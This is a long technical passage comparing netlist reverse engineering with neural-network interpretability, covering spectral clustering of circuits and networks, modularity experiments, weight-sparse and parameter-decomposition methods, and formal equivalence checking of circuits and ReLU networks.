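Finding the split with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so programs solve an easier problem. Spectral clustering gives each node a number instead of a group, and chooses the numbers so that strongly connected nodes get similar ones. With A for the table of edge weights and D for the table of degrees, the numbers u come from the equation:

```
(D − A)·u = λ·D·u
```

The smallest solution, λ = 0, gives every node the same number, so it can't split them. For the two triangles, the next smallest is λ ≈ 0.20, which gives nodes 1 to 6 the numbers 1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1 and −1. The signs separate the triangles, and the two nodes that connect them have the numbers closest to zero. To find k groups, the program uses each node's numbers from the first k solutions as its coordinates, then groups nearby points.

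Chip designers applied this kind of mathematics to netlists long before reverse engineers did. Hagen and Kahng (1992) proved in *New Spectral Methods for Ratio Cut Partitioning and Clustering* that the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the connections gives a good estimate of the best possible score on a related measure, the ratio cut. Designers split netlists for purposes such as layout and testing. A split with few crossing wires is useful for layout even if neither half is a module, but a reverse engineer needs both halves to be modules.

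### How well clustering recovers known blocks

Karadağ and colleagues list several attempts to find modules this way. Couch and colleagues used an approximation of the n-cut in 2016, and Weber and colleagues applied graph clustering algorithms to netlists in 2022. Werner, Lippmann and colleagues refined their clusters using other structural properties and also looked at drawings of the netlist in *Reverse Engineering of Cryptographic Cores by Structural Interpretation through Graph Analysis* (2018).

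The highest reported scores come from methods that start with a plan of the chip. Cakir and Malik (2018), in *Reverse Engineering Digital ICs through Geometric Embedding of Circuit Graphs*, used the connections to give each wire a position in space. They did the same for the plan, a reference design whose blocks were known, and then matched the two sets of points. On designs including the multi-core processor OpenSPARC T1, this method assigned over 90% of the gates to the right block.

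Their follow-up, *Revealing cluster hierarchy in gate-level ics using block diagrams* (2019), needs only a block diagram with the relative sizes of the blocks. It clusters the gates, matches each cluster to a block, and again gets over 90% right, with OpenSPARC T1 among the tests. This requires much less information than a full reference design, and a data sheet might provide some of it. But the program still takes the number of clusters and their rough sizes from the diagram, and an analyst with an undocumented chip would have to guess both.

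Baehr and colleagues tested how much such guesses matter. They used two open-source designs, the execution stage of a RISC-V processor and the part of an AES encryption circuit that expands the key. Two teams synthesized each design with different tools, options and gate libraries. The results looked very different. For example, the processor's multiplication and division unit took 24,297 gates in one version and 12,424 in the other. The researchers then ran four clustering methods with a range of settings, 33 combinations in all, and scored the clusters by NMI.

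Settings that worked well on one version of a design also tended to work well on the other, but they did not carry over from the processor to the encryption circuit. An analyst who suspects that a chip contains a particular open-source core can therefore synthesize that core, find good settings on the copy, and use them on the chip. Without such a copy, the analyst has no obvious way to choose settings.

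Baehr and colleagues add that no existing method divides a netlist perfectly into functional modules. If even a few gates are in the wrong cluster, formal comparison with a known module no longer works in the next step, and the analyst has to use approximate matching instead.

### Wires that touch everything

The 4-bit adder and its register show how the density assumption can fail. If each connection from one gate's output to another gate's input counts as an edge, excluding `load`, the clock and the wires from outside, the circuit has 26 edges. Four of them run from the adder to the register and its multiplexers, one for each bit. Only two run from column 1 to column 2, because only the carry passes between them. The n-cut is therefore lower for a split between columns 1 and 2, which cuts both the adder and the register in half, than for a split that separates the adder from the register.

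Adding `load` changes this, but the outcome depends on how the analyst draws it. A graph edge joins two nodes, while `load` touches four multiplexers. One option is to connect all four to one another, which takes six edges. Another is to use the same six edges but give each a weight of 1/3, so that wires with many ends don't dominate the graph. These are the n-cuts for both splits, where lower is better:

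| How the graph shows `load` | Split between columns 1 and 2 | Split between adder and register |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Six edges of weight 1 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Six edges of weight 1/3 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The split between modules gets the better n-cut score in only one of the three cases. Leaving `load` out also disconnects the lowest bit's sum gate, multiplexer and flip-flop from everything else, so splitting off those three gives the best score, 0.

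The choice matters more on a whole chip, where a reset line may reach almost every flip-flop. If one reset reached all 22,134 flip-flops in the OpenTitan security chip, joining every pair would add about 245 million edges and obscure the graph's other connections. Buses, the shared wires over which modules exchange data, cause a similar problem because they connect modules that may have little else in common. Deleting such wires is a reasonable fix, but it discards evidence. Subramanyan and colleagues, for example, separated the seven cores of their large test chip by tracing resets, which worked because each core had its own reset signal.

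A second cue is position on the chip, which doesn't depend on how the analyst represents the wires and also helps to group flip-flops into registers. Karadağ and colleagues mention a graph neural network that uses cell positions to divide a netlist into clusters. But *Recent Directions in Netlist Partitioning*, an older survey for chip designers, points out that the blocks in a hardware description don't necessarily match blocks in the layout, so position is an imperfect guide to them. A register file described in a few lines of code, for example, can take up a large part of the chip.

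### Clusters in the weights of trained networks

Netlist researchers can compare their clusters with the circuit's original modules, but a trained network has no list of modules to compare with. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) instead compared networks with shuffled copies of themselves. They treated each neuron as a node and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of an edge, then used spectral clustering to divide each network into 12 clusters. In convolutional networks, which apply the same weights across the whole image, each node was a channel, which consists of all the copies of one neuron. They then shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the result, repeating this 50 times, or 100 times for the largest networks.

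The shuffling is an important control because any uneven set of weights can be split into clusters to some extent. If connections were unrelated to the clusters, about 92% of each cluster's connections would lead out of it. In untrained, fully connected networks, the figure is only 85% to 87%, because the algorithm picks the best clusters it can find.

The table shows some of the results, converted to the average percentage of a cluster's connection weight that leads out of the cluster. Pruning removes the smallest weights, here until only a tenth remain. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of photographs.

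| Network | Trained | Shuffled | Networks that beat every shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 83.5 | 84.7 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, pruned | 74.0 | 76.5 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, pruned, with dropout | 69.6 | 77.1 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, pruned | 87.2 | 83.6 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned, with dropout | 52.8 | 66.5 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65.0 | 68.4 | 1 of 1 |
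| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.4 | 34.9 | 1 of 1 |

Most of the networks in the table are more clustered than chance would explain, but the effects are usually small. ResNet-50 lies about 60 standard deviations from the average of its shuffles, so the difference is certainly real, but it amounts to only one connection in 200. The network's low figures come mostly from something that shuffling preserves, such as the arrangement of its layers. The same is true of Inception-V3, a network with parallel branches, where 24.2% of the weight led out of the clusters before shuffling and 24.5% after.

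Much of the apparent benefit of pruning has a similar explanation, because any graph with fewer edges is easier to cut. Pruning the fully connected network reduced its figure by 9.5 percentage points, but the figure for the shuffled copies also fell, by 8.2 points.

The results also depend on choices in training and analysis. L₁ regularization, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, left pruned MNIST networks far less clustered than their shuffles, at 84% compared with 23%. Under another penalty, L₂, some networks had an n-cut of almost zero because a few small groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues considered these scores misleading and trained replacement networks. When they divided the networks into two clusters instead of 12, none of 40 pruned networks was more clustered than its shuffles, although most were with four, seven or ten.

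An experiment by Filan and colleagues shows why a cluster need not be a meaningful part. They trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels and were no more clustered than shuffled versions of themselves. With 3,000 images and no dropout, all ten networks memorized the labels and were more clustered than every shuffled version, by a slightly larger margin than similar networks trained on real digits. Clusters seem to form when a network learns something, even if its task has no sensible subtasks.

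### Dense weights and the residual stream

These experiments covered only image classifiers. The density assumption has an extra problem in transformers, because each layer adds its output to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, and every later layer reads from that list. The residual stream works much like a bus that connects every module on a chip.

If each number in the residual stream is a node in the graph, the clusters depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Suppose two neurons write to a stream of two numbers, and two later neurons read from it:

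```
             writer 1      writer 2       reader 1      reader 2
original     (1, 0)        (0, 1)         (1, 0)        (0, 1)
rotated      (0.71, 0.71)  (−0.71, 0.71)  (0.71, 0.71)  (−0.71, 0.71)
```

In the original coordinates, the graph has two disconnected parts, so the n-cut is 0. After the rotation, every neuron connects equally strongly to both numbers, and no split into two has an n-cut below 1. Reader 1 still receives exactly what writer 1 sends and nothing from writer 2, so the computation hasn't changed.

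The analyst can avoid this by leaving the stream out and connecting the neurons directly. The weight of each edge is then the product of what one neuron writes and what the other reads:

```
edge from s to t = (output weights of s) · (input weights of t)
```

This gives 1 for the matching pairs and 0 for the others in either set of coordinates. The resulting graph is very dense, since two directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are rarely exactly perpendicular. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, so there are about 623 million possible edges between neurons in different layers, not counting attention. Most would be weak, but the analyst has to decide whether a million weak edges matter more than one strong one. Attribution graphs, like those of Ameisen and colleagues, reduce the problem by keeping only the connections that matter on one prompt, so clusters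 found in them may not apply to other prompts.

Image networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers, have a milder version of the problem. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) addresses it by treating a unit that feeds several layers as several separate neurons. This keeps the shared unit from linking otherwise separate parts of the graph, much as deleting a reset line does in a netlist.

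### Removing a cluster to see whether it matters

Hod and colleagues then tested whether the clusters do anything distinctive. They divided each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. In one test, they removed a group by setting all the weights into and out of it to zero, and measured how much accuracy the network lost. In another, they generated an image designed to activate the whole group as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly activate every neuron in a group, those neurons probably respond to related things.

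They summarized each test in two ways. The Fisher statistic shows whether unusually many clusters rank near the top when compared with random groups, and would be about 0.98 by chance. The average effect is 1 if the typical cluster is no different from a random group, and higher if it matters more or responds more strongly. These results are for clusters based on the weights of the whole network:

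| Network | Accuracy loss: Fisher | Accuracy loss: average | Image test: Fisher | Image test: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | not tested | not tested |

The two summaries often conflict. In every network, more clusters than expected were unusually important, but in three of the five, removing a typical cluster did less damage than removing a random group. For a single cluster, a score of 0.68 would mean about half the damage of removing a random group. Clustering therefore seems to find some groups worth studying among many that are not.

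The clusters also don't correspond to the categories that the networks were trained to recognize. Hod and colleagues measured how unevenly each removal affected different classes of image. Removing a cluster that handles only cats, for example, should affect images of cats more than other images. On average, removing a cluster affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group, whichever network or clustering method they used.

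They also built graphs from the correlations between neurons' activations instead of from the weights, and found no clear overall difference. This is encouraging for the comparison with netlists because it suggests an analyst can find important groups from the connections alone, without running the network. The VGG trained on CIFAR-10 is a partial exception. Its correlation-based clusters did much better on the image test, with Fisher statistics of 2.34 and 2.67, compared with 1.46 and 1.00 for weight-based clusters.

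Passing both tests does not show what a cluster computes. Removing the cluster shows only that the network depends on those neurons, just as disabling a transistor in the 6502 could show only that Donkey Kong depended on it. Hod and colleagues therefore recommend their method for picking out groups of neurons that deserve closer study.

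## Hierarchy that synthesis erased and structure that training may not have made

The main objection to comparing the two tasks is that a netlist analyst recovers modules that engineers designed, while an interpretability researcher may be looking for parts that never existed. Both claims need qualifying, because synthesis can destroy a designed module completely, and some circuits that nobody designed have modules.

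### Modules that don't survive synthesis

Suppose two modules both receive the 4-bit numbers a and b. One is the 14-gate adder from the earlier examples. The other checks whether a and b are equal:

```
equal = NOT( (a[0] XOR b[0]) OR (a[1] XOR b[1])
          OR (a[2] XOR b[2]) OR (a[3] XOR b[3]) )
```

The check takes eight gates: four XORs, three ORs and a NOT. But the adder already computes the same four XORs, so a synthesis tool that optimizes across module boundaries can delete the duplicates, reducing the total from 22 gates to 18. The four shared gates then belong to both modules. If an analyst assigns each gate to only one module and gives the shared gates to the adder, the four gates left over test whether a 4-bit word is zero.

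The 18 gates divide more neatly into three parts: the shared XORs, the rest of the adder and the zero test. The engineers did not have these parts in mind, but each gate belongs to exactly one of them. The more useful description depends on the analyst's purpose. An analyst collecting evidence that a competitor copied a design needs the engineers' modules, while one choosing where to inject a fault needs to know that a fault in one XOR gate can corrupt both the sum and the comparison.

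Synthesis can also remove a module without leaving any trace. An engineer might test for equality by subtracting the numbers and checking for zero:

```
equal = ((a - b) == 0)
```

If nothing else uses the difference, an optimizer can replace the subtractor with the eight gates above. No algorithm could then recover the subtractor, because `a == b` would have produced the same netlist. More generally, Meade and colleagues point out that a change in the high-level code can change the correct grouping without changing any gates. They list choosing between several defensible groupings among the main difficulties of dividing up a netlist, but in their own tests they assume each netlist has only one.

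Registers usually survive synthesis better than the logic between them, because synthesis mostly rearranges gates and leaves flip-flops in place. The exception is retiming, which moves flip-flops through the logic to balance delays. The survival of registers may partly explain why Efe and colleagues' AI agents succeeded only with pieces built around groups of flip-flops. Karadağ and colleagues recommend testing every method on netlists synthesized with several optimization strategies. Such tests would show how much each method depends on boundaries that a real chip may lack.

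### Circuits that nobody designed

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to configure an FPGA. A program generated random configurations, tried each one on the real chip, and bred new configurations from the best. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 logic cells and no clock. After about 5,000 generations it worked almost perfectly.

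Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and found that only 32 were needed. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. It also worked less well on a different part of the same chip. The circuit apparently relied on physical properties of the silicon that a netlist leaves out, so no grouping of the gates could have fully explained it. Neural networks don't have this problem, since their weights and architecture determine their output almost completely.

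Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated circuits made of NAND gates in 2005, and found a condition under which modules appeared. They alternated between two goals:

```
goal 1:  (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)
goal 2:  (x XOR y) OR  (z XOR w)
```

Circuits that evolved towards a single fixed goal reached it, but typically with tangled wiring. When the goal switched every 20 generations, the circuits developed a separate module for each XOR and a third part that combined the results. These circuits can adapt to the new goal by changing a few connections in the third part. The XOR modules are as easy to recognise as textbook ones, although no designer chose them.

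Language models also learn many tasks that share subtasks in different combinations, which might encourage modules in a similar way. The resemblance is loose, because training mixes the tasks instead of alternating between them, and adjusts weights gradually instead of selecting among whole circuits.

### Whether subtasks get their own weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested whether ordinary training separates subtasks. They trained a network on a whole task and froze its weights. They then gave each weight an on-off switch and trained only the switches, on one subtask, with a penalty for every weight left on. The weights that stayed on were the network's module for that subtask.

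In one experiment, neural networks learned to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, depending on an extra input. The modules for addition and multiplication shared many weights in the input and output layers but fewer in between. With only the addition weights switched on, a feedforward network tended to add even when the extra input called for multiplication. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to produce invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

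Other networks, feedforward and LSTM, had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The feedforward network received only one pair at a time, so it could have used a single adder for both, but the networks learned two. With only the weights for a + b switched on, the feedforward network always got that sum right but got c + d right only 1% of the time, no better than guessing. With those weights switched off and all others on, it got c + d right 94% of the time and a + b 20%. The LSTM separated the two sums more cleanly, scoring 100% and 2% in the same test.

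Chips contain duplicate adders too, but usually as copies of one design, so an analyst who has identified one can recognise the next. The network learned each adder separately, so the two may work differently. Csordás and colleagues suspect that networks rarely reuse a module because routing data to it is difficult. The same weights have to route the data and transform it, whereas a chip can route data with wires and multiplexers.

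The lack of reuse also appeared in a language task, translating commands such as "jump twice" into moves. Csordás and colleagues trained a model on all the commands, then kept only the weights it needed for examples that never combined "jump" with other words. These examples contained enough information to work out all the rules, but the remaining weights did poorly on combinations with "jump". The model had apparently stored some combinations separately instead of applying a general rule.

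In image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues found weights that mattered for only one class. Removing the weights specific to airplanes made the network mistake airplanes for birds and ships, which also often appear against a blue background. But Hod and colleagues found that their clusters of neurons did not specialize in particular classes. Both results can be true, because two subtasks can use the same neuron through different incoming weights.

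Researchers have to name the subtask before training the switches, which is an important limitation for reverse engineering. They can use the method to confirm a suspected module but not to discover an unexpected one.

### Training networks to have readable parts

Researchers can instead train a network so that its parts are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

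They then looked for the smallest network circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The sparse models needed network circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model did this with two neurons and an attention head. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The task uses nine of the 41 connections between these components and the rest of the network.

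*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, and that the same was not true of ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the small models, the concepts needed for harder tasks were often spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

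Training a sparse model is a little like telling a synthesis tool to preserve module boundaries. Both make the result easier to read without showing that the usual process would have left the same parts. To investigate ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small translators between their activations. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

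### Splitting weights that are already trained

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in an existing network's weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) motivates this approach by arguing that activation-based methods show what was active on an input but don't provide a standard way to divide the model itself into reusable mechanisms.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes three criteria for such a division. The parts should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each part should be simple. The paper argues that parts that meet all three can rightly be called the network's underlying mechanisms. Its method was impractical for large models because each part took as much memory as the whole network, and the method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models only within a narrow range of settings.

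Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the parts much smaller. They wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of pieces, each of which reads one direction v and writes one direction u:

```
W   ≈ Σ_c u_c · v_cᵀ
W·x ≈ Σ_c (v_c · x) · u_c
```

A second network predicts which pieces matter for a given input. Training then removes random amounts of the other pieces and checks that the output stays the same. This method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including some on which the earlier method had failed.

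The method removes random amounts, instead of removing all the unimportant pieces at once, because pieces can cancel out. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. A test that only removed them together could classify both as unimportant even though the network was using both.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, replaced some of the random removals with an adversarial search for the most damaging combination. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition had 38,912 pieces available but used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. It processed a quarter as many tokens as the model's original training, with several passes through the model at each step.

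Using only the pieces that mattered, the model predicted text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. Other ways of removing the unimportant pieces gave figures from 8% to 27%, so the pieces are far from a complete account of even this small model.

Some of the pieces cross boundaries that the network's designers specified, such as those between attention heads. The model's second attention layer has six heads, one of which mostly attends to the previous token. In the decomposition, this behaviour comes from a pair of pieces that spans several heads, and removing one of them greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of the mechanism, much as following the engineers' module list can miss gates that synthesis has shared between modules.

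In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions. Their method learns activation features and weight pieces together, so that one feature switches on each piece. It also requires the pieces to reproduce the weight matrix's own output, instead of only the model's final output. They tested one matrix in each of three models. They gave a judge model four texts that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20.

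| Model | Adversarial method | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 |

The new method's pieces are clearly easier to interpret on the larger models, and they were also easier to edit. On Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces linked to one feature was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method. But Cao and colleagues dropped two earlier requirements because they had mixed or harmful effects on the method's scores. The pieces no longer have to add up to the original weights, and the unimportant ones no longer have to be removable in any combination. There is therefore less reason to think that the new pieces are the network's own mechanisms.

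### Modules that compress and predict

One reply to the objection is that a module doesn't need a designer to be real. On this view, it is real if a description of the system that uses it is shorter than a list of every part and correctly predicts what the system will do. By this standard, Kashtan and Alon's XOR modules are real because they can be used to predict which connections must change when the goal changes, but the subtractor that synthesis removed is not, even though an engineer wrote it.

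Prediction has to mean more than reproducing known results. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with one invented piece for each training example, which gives the right output on its own. This decomposition would use only one piece per input and make no errors on the training data, but it would be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. It is ruled out if the output must stay correct when any combination of the other pieces is removed, because those left in would interfere.

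A network circuit from Gao and colleagues passes a harder test. One of their sparse models closes a list with one bracket or two depending on the average of an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. This mechanism should therefore fail on a very long nested list, which would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, which were not used to find the mechanism.

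Compression is harder to pin down because the shortest description depends on what the analyst counts. Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces into larger parts by minimizing a description length, which includes a setting α for how heavily to count the size of the parts. For two pieces that are important equally often, the rule is roughly:

```
merge if  α < q / (1 − q) · log₂(k) / 2
```

Here k is the number of parts, and q is how often one piece is important when the other is. With 10,000 parts and q = 0.5, the limit is about 6.6, so the two pieces form one part at α = 5 but remain separate at α = 10. Nothing in the network determines α, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune it carefully. The 18-gate example is similarly ambiguous, because an analyst can describe it as two overlapping modules or three separate ones.

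Different runs of the method also find different pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from other random starting points, the best-matching pieces had an average similarity of 0.28 (1 would mean identical), compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. The directions that the pieces read and write scored about 0.5 when compared separately, while features from transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.61 to 0.81. But the method used about the same number of pieces even when up to eight times as many were available, whereas transcoders used almost all their available features. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful sets of mechanisms instead of one correct set.

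That would not make the sets arbitrary. An analyst can prove that both descriptions of the 18 gates compute the same function as the netlist, but the network's pieces have no such guarantee. When the adversary searched for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces, it changed the model's predictions moderately after 20 steps and drastically after 320.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider perfect robustness desirable. In a network with superposition, each unused piece adds a little noise, and an adversary can remove all the pieces whose noise pushes one way and keep the rest. They propose requiring robustness only to removals that people might realistically make. That standard is sensible for editing a model but less reassuring for someone looking for the equivalent of a hardware Trojan with a rare trigger.

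## Proving that two circuits, or two networks, compute the same thing

Reverse engineers who rewrite part of a netlist as readable RTL can use combinational equivalence checking to prove the rewrite correct, as Efe and colleagues did with the code from their AI agents. Chip designers use the same technique to check that synthesis has not changed what a design computes.

Combinational logic has no flip-flops. If two circuits have matching flip-flops, a program can compare them as combinational logic by treating each flip-flop's output as a circuit input and its next value as a circuit output.

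### Turning a miter into a satisfiability problem

An adder column with input bits a and b and incoming carry c can compute its outgoing carry in more than one way. A miter compares two of them:

```
carry1 = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))
carry2 = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b))
miter  = carry1 XOR carry2
```

XOR and OR give different results when a and b are both 1, so it isn't obvious that the carries always agree. To check, a program gives every wire a variable and translates every gate into clauses, which are conditions joined by OR. For a gate z = x AND y, the clauses are:

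```
(NOT z OR x)     (NOT z OR y)     (z OR NOT x OR NOT y)
```

One more clause requires the miter to output 1. A satisfiability (SAT) solver then searches for values that satisfy all the clauses at once. Here it could proceed like this:

1. If the miter outputs 1, one of the carries is 0. Both carries are 1 whenever `a AND b` is 1, so `a AND b` must be 0.
2. Try a = 1. Then b is 0, XOR and OR both give 1, and both carries equal c, so they can't differ.
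3. Try a = 0. XOR and OR both give b, and both carries equal `c AND b`, so again they can't differ.

These two cases cover all eight inputs, and neither contains a solution. Any input on which the circuits differed would be a solution, so they are equivalent. If the second circuit had been `(a AND b) OR (c AND b)`, the solver would have returned a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the only input on which the two differ.

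A faulty solver could wrongly report "no solution". Solvers can therefore log the clauses they derive, ending with an empty clause that nothing can satisfy, so that a separate program can check each step. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes solvers for circuit equivalence that log such proofs. KIT (2026) reports that a version of its parallel solver Mallob with real-time proof checking did significantly worse in that year's SAT Competition but gave much greater confidence in its results.

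### Decision diagrams, merged points and multipliers

An older method builds a binary decision diagram for each circuit. The diagram tests the inputs in a fixed order, skips tests that make no difference and stores identical parts only once. The carry needs four tests, because both paths that depend on c share one:

```
a = 0:   b = 0 → 0          b = 1 → test c
a = 1:   b = 0 → test c     b = 1 → 1
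```

For a given order of tests, every function has exactly one such diagram, so two circuits are equivalent if their diagrams are identical. The order can greatly affect a diagram's size. An adder's diagrams stay small if the tests alternate between the bits of the two numbers, but grow exponentially if all the bits of one number come first. The diagram for a multiplier's middle output bit grows exponentially under every order. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that decision diagrams were the usual method until about 2000, when SAT solvers began to replace them because they handled large circuits better.

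Most current tools first look for equivalent points inside the two circuits, rather than giving the solver the whole miter at once. *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (2018) describes this process, called SAT sweeping. The program simulates both circuits on random inputs and notes which wires always agree. It then runs the solver on each such pair and merges the two wires if the solver proves them equivalent. If the solver finds a counterexample, the program simulates that input too, which may separate other pairs that had agreed by chance. In two versions of a 32-bit adder, once the program has merged the carries out of column 9, it can compare column 10 without going back to the inputs.

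Multipliers are much harder because they contain long chains of XOR gates. Changing any one input of an XOR changes its output, so a solver learns little until it has fixed nearly all the inputs. Algebraic methods avoid this by treating the bits as numbers:

```
x AND y  =  xy          x XOR y  =  x + y − 2xy          NOT x  =  1 − x
```

To check a multiplier, a program writes the output as a weighted sum of its bits, then works backwards, replacing each bit with the formula for its gate until only the inputs remain. The result should be the product of the two input numbers. Many terms cancel along the way. For example, in a column that adds two bits, a and b, the carry is ab and the sum is a + b − 2ab. The carry is worth twice as much as the sum, so the column's total is 2ab + (a + b − 2ab) = a + b. Synthesis can break up the adder columns, which delays these cancellations and can make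 the formulas very large.

Chen and colleagues use a different exact method based on arithmetic. It gives each input a probability of being 1, chosen so that two circuits are equivalent exactly when their output probabilities match. The method took 4 minutes to prove that the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers were equivalent, which modern SAT solvers could not do in 12 hours. But the numbers have 2ᴺ binary digits for N inputs, so with 32 inputs each one fills half a gigabyte.

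The SAT solver and the arithmetic method complement each other. In one industrial circuit, Chen and colleagues had 48 pairs of internal points to check. The SAT solver could not solve ten of them within an hour each, but the arithmetic method solved each of those in at most 132 seconds. The arithmetic method failed on 16 others, which the solver proved in less than a hundredth of a second each. The number of gates predicted difficulty poorly, as the solver failed on a pair with 950 gates but quickly proved one with 4,280.

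### Why hard problems are often easy in practice

Combinational equivalence checking is coNP-complete. A single input that produces different outputs is enough to show that two circuits differ, but no known method always gives a short proof that they are the same. Every known algorithm takes exponential time on some circuits.

When engineers compare two circuits, one is usually a modified version of the other. The two share many internal points, so sweeping breaks the proof into small steps. A reverse engineer comparing a netlist with recovered RTL has the same advantage if the RTL keeps the original registers and words. The advantage shrinks if the two sides compute the same function by unrelated methods, as two very different multipliers might.

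### Three claims about a pair of networks

For neural networks, "computes the same thing" can mean at least three things:

```
equal everywhere:      f(x) = g(x)           for every x
within a tolerance:    |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ     for every x in a chosen region
on a distribution:     f(x) = g(x)           with probability at least 1 − ε
```

Hardware checks establish the first. Most interpretability research offers evidence for the third, from a sample of inputs.

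*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows how much the choice of inputs can matter. Its example is a classifier of handwritten digits that is a decision tree, not a neural network. The tree reads an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 test images, 11 of the blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction, but doing so on all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, takes 15. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found two inputs that the tree classifies differently but that would be indistinguishable without that block.

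Most of those 4.3 billion inputs don't look like digits, so a user who only submits digits may not care about them, but they matter if someone can choose inputs to cause trouble. The tree's structure made the full check practical here, but Simas proves that for a model given as a circuit, checking whether even one input variable is unnecessary is coNP-complete.

### Splitting a ReLU network into linear cases

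A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without going through them one by one. A ReLU neuron has only two cases, since it either outputs 0 or passes its input on unchanged. Once the case for every neuron is fixed, the whole network is linear. Here are two small networks that both compute the absolute value of x:

```
f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − x

x ≥ 0:   f = x + 0  = x        g = 2x − x = x
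x ≤ 0:   f = 0 − x  = −x       g = 0 − x  = −x
```

Two cases prove that f and g are equal for every real number.

To encode a neuron y = ReLU(z) for a solver, a verifier first finds a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z. If l is negative and u is positive, both cases are possible, and the verifier adds a switch s that is either 0 or 1:

```
y ≥ 0      y ≥ z      y ≤ u·s      y ≤ z − l·(1 − s)
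```

Setting s to 0 forces y to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces y to equal z. With n such neurons there can be 2ⁿ combinations of switches. (A network whose weights and activations take only two values can go to a SAT solver directly.)

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Proving that no such input exists is therefore coNP-complete, like circuit equivalence. The reason is that neurons can represent logical formulas. If p, q and r are each 0 or 1, the clause "p or q or not r" becomes:

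```
1 − ReLU(r − p − q)
```

This is 0 when r is 1 and the other two are 0. Otherwise it is 1. Other neurons can reject inputs that are neither 0 nor 1, so a verifier that always worked quickly would also solve every SAT problem quickly.

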